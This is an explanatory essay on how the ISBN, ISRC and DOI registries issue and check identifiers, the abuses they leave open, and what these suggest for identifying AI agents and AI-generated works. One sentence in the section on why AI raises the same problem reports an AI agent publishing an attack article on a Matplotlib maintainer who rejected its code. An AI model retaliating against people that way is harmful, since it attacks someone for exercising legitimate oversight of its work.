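# Lessons from the ISBN, ISRC and DOI registries for identifying AI agents and their outputs

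## What a registry identifier is and what it can prove

The thirteen-digit number under the barcode on the back of a book is its ISBN, or International Standard Book Number. The barcode contains only this number. When a bookseller scans it, the shop's computer looks up the title and price in a database and shows them on the till, as GS1, which runs the worldwide barcode numbering scheme, explains in *Are the description and price of the item included in the barcode?* If the database has the wrong price, the customer sees the wrong price. If a printer puts another book's barcode on the cover, the till shows the other book.

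A registry identifier, such as an ISBN, is a code that names one thing and is issued under rules kept by a recognised body. Owners of sound recordings assign ISRCs (International Standard Recording Codes) to them. Publishers write the records for DOIs (Digital Object Identifiers), the persistent links given to scholarly papers. Researchers and companies now propose similar codes for AI agents, meaning AI systems that take actions such as buying things or writing to people with limited supervision, and for the texts, pictures and songs that AI systems generate. Some of these codes are already in use. The older systems suggest that such codes can prove less than most people assume.

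### From the registration authority to the item

The book, music and scholarly systems all assign codes through a chain of organizations. A single registration authority at the top keeps the rules and divides up the supply of codes. For books this is the International ISBN Agency in London. For recordings it is IFPI, the record industry's international trade body, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) appointed in 1989. For DOIs it is the DOI Foundation. Below the authority, registration agencies deal with applicants. Examples are national ISBN agencies and Crossref, which registers DOIs for scholarly publishers. The agencies give codes to registrants, which are the publishers, record labels and other parties with the right to create identifiers. The registrant then puts a code on an item.

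The ISBN of the International ISBN Agency's *ISBN Users' Manual* (2017), 978-92-95055-12-4, shows how the chain works. GS1 supplied the 978, which it reserves for books. The 92 stands for a registration group, usually a country, region or language area, and 95055 stands for the publisher, here the agency itself. The publisher chose 12 for this edition, and the last digit is a check on the others. A registrant receives the prefix, which is everything up to and including the publisher's digits, and completes it for each item.

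Codes move down this chain in two steps. Allocation gives a registrant a prefix or range of codes, and assignment attaches one code to one item. The International ISRC Registration Authority's *International Standard Recording Code (ISRC) Handbook* (2021) makes this distinction, while the ISBN manual uses "assign" for both steps. At allocation, the agency deals with a person or company, and the books or songs may not exist yet. At assignment, the item exists or nearly does, but the agency is usually not involved. An agency that allocates a block of a thousand numbers has therefore checked, at most, who requested them.

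The same organization can carry out both steps. According to the DOI Foundation's *Defining a Prefix Allocation Policy*, some DOI agencies keep a single prefix and assign every DOI themselves, while others let their customers assign them. ISBN agencies can give a self-publishing author one number from a shared prefix. In a few countries, the ISBN agency also assigns ISBNs to books that arrive without one under legal deposit, the rule that publishers must send copies to a national library. This is a rare case in which the agency has the book itself. Otherwise, even an agency that assigns the code generally works from the applicant's description.

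### Four claims in one number

People tend to assume that an identifier is well formed, that somebody issued it, that it belongs to the item carrying it, and that the record about the item is true. Each assumption needs a different check, and the checks take more work in roughly that order.

Checking that an ISBN is well formed takes only arithmetic. Its digits, multiplied alternately by 1 and 3, must add up to a multiple of ten, and for the manual's own number the total is 130. One mistyped digit always spoils the total. Swapping two neighbouring digits usually does too, except when they differ by five, so 9789295055124 and 9789290555124 both pass. The check digit is meant to catch typing slips. It can't expose an invented number, because anyone can work out the correct last digit. An ISRC has a fixed shape of twelve characters and no check digit. In a DOI the registrant chooses everything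 after the slash, and IANA, the body that coordinates internet naming and numbering, describes that part as a character string of any length. Almost any string that looks roughly like a DOI is therefore well formed.

Finding out whether anyone issued a code requires consulting a register. Looking up an identifier to reach its current record or location is called resolution, and for DOIs it gives a fairly clear answer, because registration makes the link work. For books and recordings, the answer can be partial. A register of publishers can show that a press received a block of numbers without showing whether the press ever used a particular number in it. The ISRC handbook requires registrants to keep a description of each recording in their own systems and only "preferably" elsewhere, so a genuine code can be missing from every public database. A failed search is therefore weaker evidence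 against an ISRC than against a DOI.

Checking whether a code belongs to an item means checking its binding, which is whatever ties an identifier to the thing it names. In the older registries, the binding is a written description in the metadata, the record that goes with the identifier. The ISRC handbook lists the title, version, main artist, duration, type and year of first publication, and any two different recordings are meant to differ in at least one of these fields. Booksellers make the same kind of check when they notice that the screen shows a cookery book but they are holding a thriller. However, a forger who copies the number can copy the title and cover as well. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), which proposes identifiers for individual running copies of AI systems, includes DOIs among the existing schemes that offer no reliable way to verify that an identifier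 corresponds to the thing claiming it.

A digital signature can tie an identifier to a specific digital file, which the identifier alone cannot do. The issuer uses a secret key to compute a value from the identifier and the exact contents of the file. Anyone with the matching public key can check that value, and the check fails if someone alters the file or moves the signature to a different one. But it also fails after harmless changes, such as when a label converts a recording from one audio format to another. The recording's ISRC stays the same after the conversion because it identifies the recording, regardless of how it is encoded.

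Cryptography can't establish whether a registry record is true. A signature can prove who made a statement, even if the statement is false. Checking the statement itself takes evidence from outside the registry, such as a contract or a phone call to the person named as author. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, warns in its *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024) that verifying a digital certificate does not imply that its claims are true. Chan and colleagues also distinguish verifiability from accuracy. ISBN agencies must correct a record when they receive proof that it is wrong, so they rely on someone else to notice the error and prove it.

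Under the registries' rules, these codes also do not prove ownership, though people read them that way. An ISBN gives no legal or copyright protection. The prefix of an ISRC does not show who owns the recording now, because the code stays the same when the recording is sold.

Leaving these claims unchecked was not a design flaw in the older systems. European publishers and distributors wanted a book number in the 1960s because they were planning to use computers for orders and stock control. Unchecked claims seldom matter for that purpose, because a publisher who misdescribes its own book loses orders. Self-interest therefore prevents many errors, but not when somebody stands to gain from a wrong record.

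### Five ways to abuse a registry

Suppose a small publisher, Marsh Lane, holds a block of a hundred ISBNs.

An *invented identifier* is a string that looks valid but that nobody registered. For example, a forger could make up an ISBN for a pamphlet by taking 978, adding nine random digits, and calculating the thirteenth, the check digit. The ISBN would pass the check-digit test, but a search of the register would find no record of it.

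A *copied identifier* is a real identifier placed on something it does not name. For example, a pirate might print the ISBN of Marsh Lane's best-selling atlas on a colouring book. A search for that ISBN succeeds, so only someone who compares the record with the book will notice that they don't match.

*False registration* means obtaining a properly issued identifier by lying about who one is or what one owns. For example, a stranger might write to the national agency claiming to be Marsh Lane's new production manager and receive a new block of numbers in the publisher's name. The numbers are genuine, but the agency's record of the registrant is false.

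*False metadata* means untrue statements in the record of a genuine identifier. For example, Marsh Lane itself publishes a diet book and lists as co-author a famous doctor who has never heard of the book. The registrant is who it claims to be, and it has put its own number on the right book.

*Shell registrants* are registrants that look separate but are secretly one party. For example, Marsh Lane's owner sets up eleven more presses under different names and addresses, then prints recommendations for each press's books in the others' books, as if the presses were unrelated.

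Checking individual ISBNs may not expose an owner who hides behind several shell registrants. Each number may be well formed, issued, and on the right book, with the right title and author in the record. Owning several imprints is also normal in publishing, and the ISBN manual provides for it. The deception lies in hiding the common ownership, so an investigator has to compare registrants, looking for shared addresses, bank details or habits. Shells also make punishment less effective, since an agency that cuts off one press leaves the others running.

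A failed check doesn't prove fraud. Publishers sometimes assign the wrong number, and the ISRC handbook has a procedure for when two recordings have the same code.

### Four questions for any registry

The abuses a registry leaves open depend mostly on four questions, one of which is who can get an identifier. According to the DOI Foundation's *Registrant Roles and Duties*, any person or organisation that wants to identify something can become a DOI registrant. Open entry is a large part of why such systems spread, but it also makes shell registrants easy to create.

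Registries also differ in what they check and at which step. A registry that examines applicants closely at allocation but never checks items afterwards has some defence against false registration and almost none against false metadata.

A registry can revoke an identifier or a registrant's right to create more of them, and the second is usually much easier. If a publisher resells its ISBNs or fails to supply proper metadata, the ISBN agency may refuse to give it any more until it complies, but nobody can recall the numbers already printed on its books. ISBN rules also require a publisher to permanently retire any number it assigns by mistake.

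Finally, a record's reliability depends on who supplied its information. The bookseller relies on a database, whose operator relies on the agency, which relies on what the publisher sent in. This is upstream trust, meaning reliance on a claim made earlier in the chain that the registry has not checked. Some of it is unavoidable, because no agency could read every book. It causes problems when people further down the chain assume the registry checked information that it only passed on.

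### Why AI raises the same problem

Shops, websites and courts dealing with AI agents are in the bookseller's position, needing to know what an unfamiliar thing is and who answers for it. Perplexity, an AI search company, has an agent that buys goods on Amazon for its users. Amazon won a preliminary injunction against it, but a US appeals court threw the injunction out in August 2026, as Law360 reported in *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*. The court held that the user, rather than Perplexity, accesses the site through the agent, according to Rijo (2026) in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. That reasoning is most useful when someone can find the user. An agent called MJ Rathbun published an article attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the charting software Matplotlib, after he rejected its code. Nobody had claimed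 responsibility when The Decoder covered the case in *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), investigators of such incidents need to establish which system acted and under whose authority, but the technical schemes for doing so were still at an early stage when the report appeared. The US standards institute NIST has begun planning a project on agent identity, but its first effort covers only agents inside organisations, according to Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. It leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, the kind a shop is most likely to worry about. Readers and listeners have a related problem with the works themselves. A watermark, a hidden signal in a text, picture or song, can indicate that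 an AI system made it, but watermarks do not normally identify which one, as Chan and colleagues point out.

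## ISBN: book numbers issued in blocks to publishers

The ISBN became an international standard in 1970, after a British and an American firm had each introduced a book numbering scheme in the late 1960s. According to the International Publishers Association's *IPA Secretary General at the International ISBN Agency's 2025 Annual General Meeting* (2025), 150 national or regional agencies supply the numbers to publishers in 200 countries or territories. Nearly everywhere, the publisher decides which number goes on which book, and the agency knows only what the publisher reports.

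### The five parts

An ISBN consists of a GS1 prefix (978 or 979), a registration group, a registrant (the publisher), a publication and a check digit. The prefix has three digits and the check digit is one. The three parts in the middle vary in length but total nine digits, so a longer registrant part leaves fewer digits for numbering books. The German-language group is the single digit 3, which leaves eight digits for the registrant and publication. A German publisher with a two-digit registrant part can number a million books, and one with a seven-digit part can number ten. The agency chooses the length based on how many books it expects the publisher to issue.

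The hyphens are only there to help human readers. Software finds the boundaries between the parts from range rules that the International ISBN Agency publishes. Some combinations of group and registrant do not exist, so an invented number is detectable if it falls in a range that nobody holds. Anyone can also look up a prefix in the free Global Register of Publishers, which covers more than a million.

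The International ISBN Agency appoints the national agencies and can revoke their appointments, but it issues numbers itself only to multinational non-governmental organisations. According to its *ISBN FAQs*, everyone else applies to the national agency where they are based, regardless of where they print or in what language. A national agency can be a company or a public body. The firm R.R. Bowker has the exclusive right to issue ISBNs in the United States, while the national library issues them in South Korea.

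### Working out the check digit

The rule for finding the last digit of 978-92-95055-12-4 multiplies the first twelve digits alternately by 1 and 3, starting with 1.

| Multiplied by | Digits | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9, 8, 2, 5, 5, 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 3 | 7, 9, 9, 0, 5, 2 | 32 | 96 |

The two products add up to 126. The next multiple of ten is 130, so the check digit is 4.

The check catches every single mistyped digit. Such an error changes the total by the difference between the right and wrong digits, or by three times that difference. Since the difference is between 1 and 9, neither amount can be a multiple of ten. Swapping two neighbouring digits changes the total by twice the difference between them, so the check misses the swap if they differ by 5. If every pair of different digits were equally common, it would miss about one swap in nine.

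The check digit does not prevent fraud. One in ten random thirteen-digit strings passes the check by chance, and a pirate who copies a real ISBN also copies its valid check digit.

### What an agency asks for

An applicant has to prove that it is based in the agency's territory, describe its publishing plans for the next few years and submit the metadata of its first book. The agency uses the plans to choose the size of the block, and if it doubts the forecast, it can at first issue a smaller block than the applicant wanted. The applicant can be a single author with one book, because the ISBN system defines a publisher as whoever initiates the production of a publication.

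After that, the publisher reports each number and its metadata, usually before the book is out. The international minimum includes the title, language, format, imprint, publisher, country and publication date. The contributor field, which holds the author's name, is optional. The agency does not normally receive the text, the contract with the author or any evidence that the named author exists.

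Bowker's *ISBN Terms Of Use* depend heavily on the applicant's word. The registrant certifies that it is a publisher in the United States or its territories. It promises to assign numbers only to publications it holds the publishing rights to, and not to sell, license or otherwise transfer its numbers. It also agrees to report the author, title, format, genre, target audience, publication date and price of forthcoming books. The terms describe no procedure for checking any of this and set no penalty for breaking a promise. Bowker also disclaims liability to the registrant for losses from anyone's use of the numbers.

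### Mistakes, sales and withdrawn books

A publisher that assigns a number by mistake and then retires it must tell the agency, which passes the correction to the organisation that keeps the bibliographic records. A publisher may not reuse the number of a book that has gone out of print, because copies survive in shops and libraries. It also may not reuse the number of a book that was never published.

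When one publisher buys another, it can use the remaining numbers in the acquired block once it has informed the agency. Existing books keep their old numbers until the new owner reprints them under its own name. The same applies when a firm buys a single title, so the number on a book can identify a company that no longer has any rights in it. If a publisher closes, its block remains tied to its name and nobody else receives the unused numbers.

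These rules keep old numbers meaningful, but they limit how an agency can punish misconduct. The manual has no procedure for cancelling a properly assigned number because its holder behaved badly, so an agency can only refuse to issue more. A publisher that fails to report its books may not face a refusal until it has used up its block and asks for another, when the agency's records still show most of its numbers as unused. A publisher that holds a hundred numbers and needs only ten may never be refused, because it may never ask for more.

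### Resold numbers

Bulk pricing makes resale attractive. An undated post on the publishing blog The Book Shepherd put the American price at $125 for one ISBN and $1,000 for a thousand, and described firms that bought in bulk and sold single numbers for about $10. At those prices, a reseller who sold all thousand would take in about $10,000, and each customer would save about $115. In *The Importance of Authorized ISBN Numbers*, Barcode Graphics warns of unauthorised resellers, including a company that calls itself isbnagency.com but is not the US agency. Barcode Graphics has an interest in the warning because it sells to the same customers.

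An author who buys such a number gets a working ISBN, but its registrant part still identifies the reseller. The same thing happens openly when a self-publishing service puts one of its own ISBNs on an author's book. Databases then usually list the service as the publisher, and an author who leaves the service needs a new ISBN.

These sources are warnings from people in the trade and do not include a count of resold numbers. Public figures on reused and invented numbers are equally poor. The manual bans reuse and makes resolving duplicate assignments one of the International ISBN Agency's tasks, which suggests that duplicates occur, but it gives no totals and does not distinguish mistakes from fraud.

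Weak monitoring probably explains this lack of reports more than good behaviour does. An agency's listed duties do not include comparing books with their records, and an agency that waits for someone to bring proof will learn only of cases that someone objects to. Still, there is little reason to invent a number where a genuine one costs $125 or less. Resale is likely to be a much more common abuse, because it saves the buyer money and the resold number works at the till.

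### Nine thousand books in a year

The clearest evidence of what open issue of ISBNs allows comes from South Korea. Publishers there must send two copies of every book with an ISBN to the National Library of Korea and the National Assembly Library, which pay for one, so an ISBN can bring the publisher a sale. The National Library issued 419,534 ISBNs in 2025, 13.5 percent more than the year before, after average growth of about 2 percent over the previous five years, according to a Korea Herald report republished by Dawn as *It took me an hour to write a book with AI* (2026).

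One company, Luminary Books, released about 9,000 titles that year, mostly with generative AI, as The Korea Times reported in *1 year, 1 publisher, 9,000 books* (2026). If each title took one ISBN, the company used about one in every 47 issued in the country. Critics accused it of using the deposit payments as a source of income. The library's payments for e-books had already grown from 12.1 million won over five months in 2016 to 262.7 million won in 2024. Luminary replied that AI was an established tool for publishers and that some bestsellers from established houses appeared to contain largely AI-generated text.

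ISBN rules do not bar books written by AI. The manual, which dates from 2017, defines a publisher by responsibility for the product. The closest it comes to addressing AI is a rule on printing on demand, which denies an ISBN to a personalised book that has limited availability and whose content the customer dictates. That rule would exclude a story that a chatbot writes for one child, but not 9,000 self-help guides on public sale. The International ISBN Agency held its annual meeting in Rabat in September 2023. By then, some agencies were receiving requests for ISBNs for AI-generated books, and publishers did not always declare them as such, according to the International Publishers Association's *IPA represented at the ISBN Annual General Meeting in Rabat, Morocco*.

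Korea responded by restricting which e-books the library accepts and pays for. In February 2026 the National Library of Korea announced that it had refused 395 of Luminary's e-books, submitted between July and September 2025, because they were too short, repetitive or compiled from public material. It was the first time the library had turned away AI publications, according to Library Learning Space (2026). In May the National Assembly passed an amendment that lets the library refuse material of low preservation value, after a committee review, and reclaim payments that a publisher obtained improperly, as reported in The Asia Business Daily's *Deposit of Mass-Produced AI Books Curbed*. Neither measure affects the books' ISBNs, although the library is also the country's ISBN agency.

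The numbers did help the library compare publishers, because every ISBN belongs to a registrant. The library said it would look more closely at deposits from publishers with above-average ISBN counts. This works as long as a mass producer uses one name. Thirty presses with 300 titles each would be harder to spot in a country that had 6,800 one-person publishing houses in 2023.

### China's licensed book numbers

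Most agencies sell or give numbers to any publisher in their territory, but China reserves them for state-licensed publishers. Under the State Council's *Administrative Regulation on Publishing (Revised in 2024)* (2024), a new publisher needs an officially recognised sponsor, qualified staff and at least 300,000 yuan in registered capital. Officials also weigh the application against a national plan for the number of publishers. Provincial authorities approve each book publisher's annual plans. Publishers may not sell or transfer ISBNs. A publisher that makes 50,000 yuan or more by doing so is fined five to ten times the gain and, in serious cases, can lose its permit.

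Private firms find and market many of China's books, but only state-owned publishers can issue book numbers, called *shuhao*, so the private firms buy them from these publishers despite the ban. *Dancing in Chains* (Cheung, 2025) reports that a number cost 10,000 to 20,000 yuan in the early 2010s and now sells for as much as 60,000, about $8,250. That is 66 times the $125 quoted for a single American number. Prices rose after the authorities cut the state publishers' allotments from 2018. Under the regulation, one sale at the top price could bring a fine of 300,000 to 600,000 yuan if nearly all of the price were profit. The openness of the market suggests that the authorities tolerate most of the trade.

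The trade in Chinese book numbers dates back to at least 2005. In May 2006 Liu Binjie, then deputy director of the agency that controlled the numbers, said on state television that they had become commodities and that some publishers relied on selling them because they could not attract manuscripts, according to CECC's *Official Discusses Economic Problems Caused by Government's Media Licensing Scheme* (2006), published by a US congressional commission that monitors human rights in China. Liu also acknowledged that the international system was never meant to limit the quantity of numbers, and that China had added the limit. CECC cites a 2005 Beijing News report that some private publishers put out more than 100 books a year, mainly with illegally bought numbers, and adds that the government had imprisoned publishers for "fraudulent" use of book numbers. Wang (2024), in *Reform Impossible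 to Achieve*, a master's thesis at Lund University, also describes private publishers' dependence on numbers from state-owned entities.

Strict entry did give the Chinese authorities what they wanted, a severe filter on content. State publishers screen manuscripts for politically sensitive content before supplying an ISBN, whereas ordinary ISBN agencies almost never read the books. Shanghai Sanhui, a private publisher known for serious political and philosophical works, released only six of the 26 books it had previewed for 2022. Most of its blocked titles failed because no state publisher would supply an ISBN, and in October 2024 the firm announced its last book.

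China's restricted ISBN system records who made a book less reliably than an open system does. When a private firm buys a number from a state publishing house, the registrant part of the number identifies the state house, even though the private firm may have chosen, paid for and sold the book. Resold ISBNs cause the same problem in the United States, but buyers there save about a hundred dollars and could have obtained numbers in their own names. Chinese private firms cannot lawfully do so. Scarcity made the licensed houses' numbers valuable and gave other firms a reason to publish under those houses' names. Other registries that limit entry should expect the same trade unless they can tell when someone other than the registrant is using an identifier.

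Many countries could not copy the Chinese model. CECC notes that the constitutions of Brazil and South Korea prohibit licensing of publications, and that the British and Swedish governments have no discretion to restrict book numbers. The constitutional ban may be one reason South Korea put its new controls on deposit payments and left the issuing of numbers open.

### When the shop has its own numbers

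*ISBN FAQs* warns publishers that without an ISBN, people will assume their books do not exist. That warning was fair when books sold through shops that ordered by number. But Amazon identifies products by its own code, the ASIN, and does not require an ISBN for an e-book, according to Earnshaw Books' *ISBN* (2022), a post by a Hong Kong publisher. The ISBN manual does not require a number for a book exclusive to a single platform, or for an e-book format that only one retailer sells.

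A book without an ISBN may not appear in any agency's register, so a search there may not distinguish it from an invented book. The agency's only sanction, refusing to issue more numbers, is also weaker because a publisher can still sell e-books on Amazon without them.

Amazon then makes the decisions that an agency would otherwise make, and it can be stricter. Since 2023 it has limited self-publishers to three new titles a day and required them to tell it about AI-generated content. Luminary averaged about 25 titles a day. An ISBN agency would struggle to impose a similar limit on a large publisher with a legitimate need for numbers. Amazon can do so because it owns the store, but its rules apply only there.

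Authors who use Amazon's self-publishing service can opt into expanded distribution by doing little more than ticking a box. Amazon then supplies their books to bookshops and libraries through the wholesaler Ingram, according to Jane Friedman's *How AI-Generated Books Could Hurt Self-Publishing Authors*. Ingram reserves the right to refuse books made with AI, but Friedman, who writes about the publishing business, doubts that anyone can detect them reliably. If she is right, Ingram has to rely largely on what authors choose to disclose.

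## ISRC: recording codes that owners assign themselves

An ISRC identifies a single recording. IFPI and RIAA's *Technological Upgrades to Registration And Recordation Functions*, a 2013 submission to the US Copyright Office, gives the example of "I Will Always Love You", which has at least three ISRCs because Dolly Parton recorded it and Whitney Houston recorded it both in the studio and live. The song itself has another kind of code, which identifies compositions. RIAA, the American record industry's trade body, runs the US agency for ISRCs.

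Radio stations and streaming services report what they play, and ISRCs help royalty societies match those reports to recordings. Many online services refuse a track without an ISRC. ISO published the standard in 1986, and by 2021 IFPI had appointed 58 agencies covering 60 territories.

### Twelve characters

The sample code in the International ISRC Registration Authority's handbook is AA-6Q7-20-00047. As in an ISBN, the hyphens are only for human readers.

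| Characters | Part | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| AA6Q7 | Prefix | The agency allocated it to the registrant |
| 20 | Year of reference | The registrant assigned the code in 2020 |
| 00047 | Designation code | The registrant chose this number for the recording |

The first two letters of an ISRC used to stand for a country and the next three characters for the registrant. The 2019 edition of the standard treats all five characters as one block, though many agencies still begin with their country's letters. The sample code should not appear on a real recording because it begins with AA, and the list of permitted opening letters in IFPI's *Valid Characters in the ISRC Prefix* starts at AD.

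Designation codes run from 00000 to 99999, so a full prefix yields 100,000 ISRCs a year. The full range becomes available again each January, when the year of reference changes. An independent artist may receive only a small range, such as 23800 to 23899, enough for 100 recordings a year. A thousand artists with ranges of that size could share one prefix, and the prefix alone would not show which of them had assigned a code.

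An ISRC prefix is a pair of letters followed by three letters or digits, so each pair allows 46,656 prefixes. The US agency had nearly used up three pairs, or about 140,000 prefixes, by February 2024, when it received a fourth, QT, according to IFPI's *New Agency Code for ISRC in the United States* (2024). In 2013 IFPI and RIAA estimated that registrants assigned about 12 million ISRCs a year worldwide, which 120 fully used prefixes could have supplied. The US agency was running out because so many separate labels and artists had asked for a prefix, and most of them can have used only a tiny part of theirs.

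An ISRC has no check digit. ISO (2003) reported that IFPI was working on an optional version with one, to catch copying errors, but the current standard doesn't include it. The tests in IFPI's *Validating an International Standard Recording Code* (2015) cover the length, the permitted characters and the first two characters. IFPI also advises treating placeholders such as GB-000-00-00000 as suspicious, along with a techno track whose code gives the year as 35. A forged code made of GB, three random characters, a recent year and five digits will pass all these tests.

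### Applying for a prefix

IFPI's *Guidelines for ISRC Agencies* (2015) sets out the application procedure, which national agencies may adapt. The applicant, who can be a company or an individual, gives a name, country, postal address, telephone number, email address and any website. They also say whether they already hold a prefix and state that they own rights in recordings.

The agency checks that the form is clear and complete, that the applicant has its headquarters or operations in the agency's territory, and that it has no earlier prefix on record. Software can do much of this by testing whether the fields contain valid data and searching past registrations. If the application passes, the agency allocates a prefix, preferably the next in sequence, and records who holds it. It then sends the registrant a letter explaining how to build codes. In its template letter, IFPI warns in bold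 type that the registrant may not assign codes to recordings that other people own.

The guidelines do not tell agencies to ask for a contract, a recording or an identity document. Only the statement about owning rights in the application distinguishes a record label from anyone else, and the agency takes it on trust. The agency keeps the applicant's contact details so that it can follow up if the codes look wrong, but a person can defeat that safeguard by giving a false name and a disposable email address.

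ISRC agencies may not judge applicants by their membership of any organisation or their standing with one. Agencies are often trade bodies, as in the United States, and could otherwise favour their own members over independent musicians. On a plain reading, the rule also stops an agency from rejecting someone merely because a royalty society or distributor has expelled them. The system is open to "bona fide" producers, which gives an agency some room to refuse a suspected fraudster, but the guidelines include no test of good faith.

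Price is not an obstacle to getting ISRCs either. In 2013, a US prefix cost a one-time fee of $80 and allowed up to 100,000 codes a year, whereas a single US ISBN costs $125.

The guidelines discourage one owner from collecting prefixes. A registrant normally needs a second prefix only if it assigns more than 100,000 codes a year, and agencies should encourage labels under the same ownership to share. This keeps an honest group's recordings together but does little about shell registrants. A search of past registrations finds only names and addresses that the agency already has, so an owner who applies through a new company looks like a new customer.

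Japan's agency, the Recording Industry Association of Japan (RIAJ), asks more of producers. Under its rules for running the system, *ISRC管理運営規程* (2024), a prefix is meant for producers who release recordings regularly or plan at least 50 a year. Smaller producers can send RIAJ the details of each recording and have it assign the code. Prefix holders must report the metadata of their recordings, which gives RIAJ a list to compare with what is on sale, though most of the information still comes from the producers.

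### Codes from a distributor

Many musicians never apply for a prefix and instead get their codes from an ISRC Manager, a company permitted to assign ISRCs to other people's recordings. Managers are often distributors that deliver music to streaming services, and some are small studios. IFPI or a national agency approves each manager and gives it a prefix for this purpose only.

IFPI's *Approval of ISRC Managers to Assign ISRCs* (2009) requires an agreement between the Manager and its client, which can be a click-through agreement on a website. The client appoints the Manager to handle a defined part of its recordings, and promises that it has not assigned codes to them and will not do so. The Manager promises to keep good records and to tell the client which codes it has assigned. It may assign codes only to recordings that the client owns, but the conditions for the agreement do not require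 it to see proof of ownership.

Suppose a guitarist uploads an album to a distributor and asks it to assign ISRCs. The distributor gives each track a code from its own prefix. Anyone who later traces the prefix through the agency will reach the distributor, and only the distributor knows which customer uploaded the album. If the guitarist forgot that an earlier distributor had assigned codes to the same tracks, each track now has two. If the guitarist stole the album from another band, the codes would look just as valid.

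A Manager can also obtain a separate prefix for one client. When the contract ends, the prefix and its records pass to the client or the next Manager. With a shared prefix, the old Manager keeps the prefix, and the client's recordings may still carry it years after that company stopped handling them.

Distributors are better placed than agencies to stop abuse, since they handle the audio files and usually the payments. But they compete for customers, some of whom will not put up with long checks. Houghton (2026) reports in *IFPI unites CD Baby, Sony, UMG & More To Fight AI Streams* that IFPI brought several large distributors into a joint effort against streaming fraud in September 2026, though some important companies had yet to join. In Japan, RIAJ accepts only companies that are registered there and work in music as Managers, with an exception for sole traders who hold a state professional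 qualification.

### What ties a code to a recording

The handbook uses the term "reference metadata" for the written description that ties an ISRC to a recording. A code without this description does not fully comply with the standard, but the registrant may keep the description only in its own systems. The only evidence of what a code identifies may therefore be a spreadsheet in a label's office. None of the description's fields shows whether a person or an AI system made the recording.

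Registrants can also put the code into the audio file. MP3 files hold it in a text tag, which anyone can change with the programs that IFPI's *Frequently Asked Questions* recommends for inserting it, so copying a hit's ISRC onto another track takes a few seconds. The handbook encourages, but doesn't require, stronger methods where possible, including watermarks, digital signatures and audio fingerprints (compact summaries of how a recording sounds).

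The handbook's main test for whether two files hold the same recording is whether creative input makes them differ. A live version, a remix or an edit that mutes the swearing needs a new code, but a high-resolution copy does not. Changing the speed or the fade-out doesn't require a new code either if the length changes by less than ten seconds. For example, a 200-second track played 4 percent faster lasts about 192 seconds, so it still counts as the same recording despite the different duration.

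A recording's code is not evidence of who owns it, partly because the recording may have been sold since the code was assigned. A Manager may also have assigned the code, and different companies can hold the rights in different countries. Co-owners choose one of themselves to assign the code, but doing so gives that person no larger share and no claim to the royalties. Agencies refuse requests for prefixes that spell out something meaningful to the registrant, partly because such a prefix would suggest that the code shows who owns the recording.

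Royalty societies use ISRCs to work out which recordings have earned money. They keep separate records of who should receive it, and those records depend largely on what their members submit. A fraudster can therefore use an ISRC as part of a false claim, even though the code alone does not prove who is owed the money.

### Mistakes and dishonest registrants

The handbook explains how to correct errors and lets registrants leave harmless ones alone. For example, if a label puts the wrong year in a code and no other code clashes with it, the label keeps the code.

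When a recording has several codes, the registrant chooses one as the preferred code and stops using the others on new releases. It tells its business partners which code it chose, and databases link the old codes to the preferred one where they can. If different parties assigned the codes, the owner who assigned first chooses, and normally keeps the earliest code.

When two recordings share a code, the parties try to leave it with the recording that received it correctly and assign a new one to the other. Sometimes both need new codes. Discs and files already in circulation usually keep the shared code, because recalling them is rarely practical.

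Under the handbook, a code assigned to an infringing recording does not normally count as a valid assignment to the original. If a pirate releases a singer's unpublished track under a code from the pirate's own prefix, the singer can therefore assign another. This matters because the two tracks are the same recording, and a recording should have only one code. The handbook leaves open what should happen to the pirate's code.

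These procedures all suit people who want the record to be right. The handbook contains no procedure for cancelling the codes of a registrant who lied, and IFPI's other rules only partly fill the gap. None of the titles in IFPI's *Download the ISRC Bulletins*, the list of its supplementary rules, mentions withdrawing a code. IFPI says national agencies must act as "controller and arbitrator" for ISRC matters in their country, but its list of their duties includes no penalties.

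IFPI's *Terms of use* for its online assignment service contain the clearest power to withdraw a code. If someone assigned codes in breach of the terms or the standard, IFPI may "deprecate and/or remove" the codes and their metadata from its database, without a refund. Deprecating a code means marking it as one that people should no longer use. The terms apply to customers of the online service. Removal affects only IFPI's database, so the code remains in every audio file and shop catalogue that already has it.

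In Japan, RIAJ can instead cancel a holder's prefix allocation if the holder assigns codes improperly, releases music for a long time without reporting metadata, ignores requests, cannot be reached or fails to pay its fee. It can also cancel for any other good reason, presumably including fraud. Cancellation stops the holder from creating more codes, but the rules do not void existing ones. A former holder must still quote those codes in licensing documents and answer RIAJ's questions about them.

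Old codes are worth leaving in place because past reports of plays refer to them, and session musicians or licensees who did nothing wrong may depend on those reports for payment. A royalty society can instead withhold money and leave the code alone. PPL (2025), the British royalty society that is also the UK's ISRC agency, treats a recording first released since 2010 as invalid if required data is missing, and holds the money until the member supplies the data. It can also put a member's whole account on hold. That is a stronger incentive than anything in the ISRC rules, but the policy is aimed at incomplete records, so a fraudster can avoid it by filling in every field.

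### A search before the code

For most of the system's history, nobody could look up all the codes in use. In 2013 IFPI and RIAA could only estimate how many codes registrants assigned each year, and they expected a central registry "in the near future". A public search site opened in 2016 with data on nearly 20 million recordings (Music Business Worldwide, *SoundExchange and IFPI introduce automatic ISRC assignment for individual recordings*). SoundExchange, a US organisation that collects royalties for digital plays, supplies the data, and RIAA named it the authoritative source of US codes in 2020. Paul Jessop, who ran the US agency, said at the time that people routinely asked how to tell whether a code was correct (Hollabaugh 2020, *RIAA Designates SoundExchange As Authoritative Source Of U.S. ISRC Data*).

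On 2 June 2026 IFPI (2026) and SoundExchange announced a service that searches this dataset, now more than 150 million recordings, before it issues a code. It is mainly for small labels and musicians who release their own work. IFPI's *Assign ISRC Online* describes the procedure. The customer opens an account, pays £15 plus tax for 30 credits, and enters the artist, title, version, year of first publication and duration. The customer also states whether the item is a sound recording or a music video and whether it needs a parental warning. The search costs one credit. If it finds the recording, the customer receives the existing code. Otherwise the service assigns a new one for two more credits, so 30 credits buy ten new codes at £1.50 each before tax.

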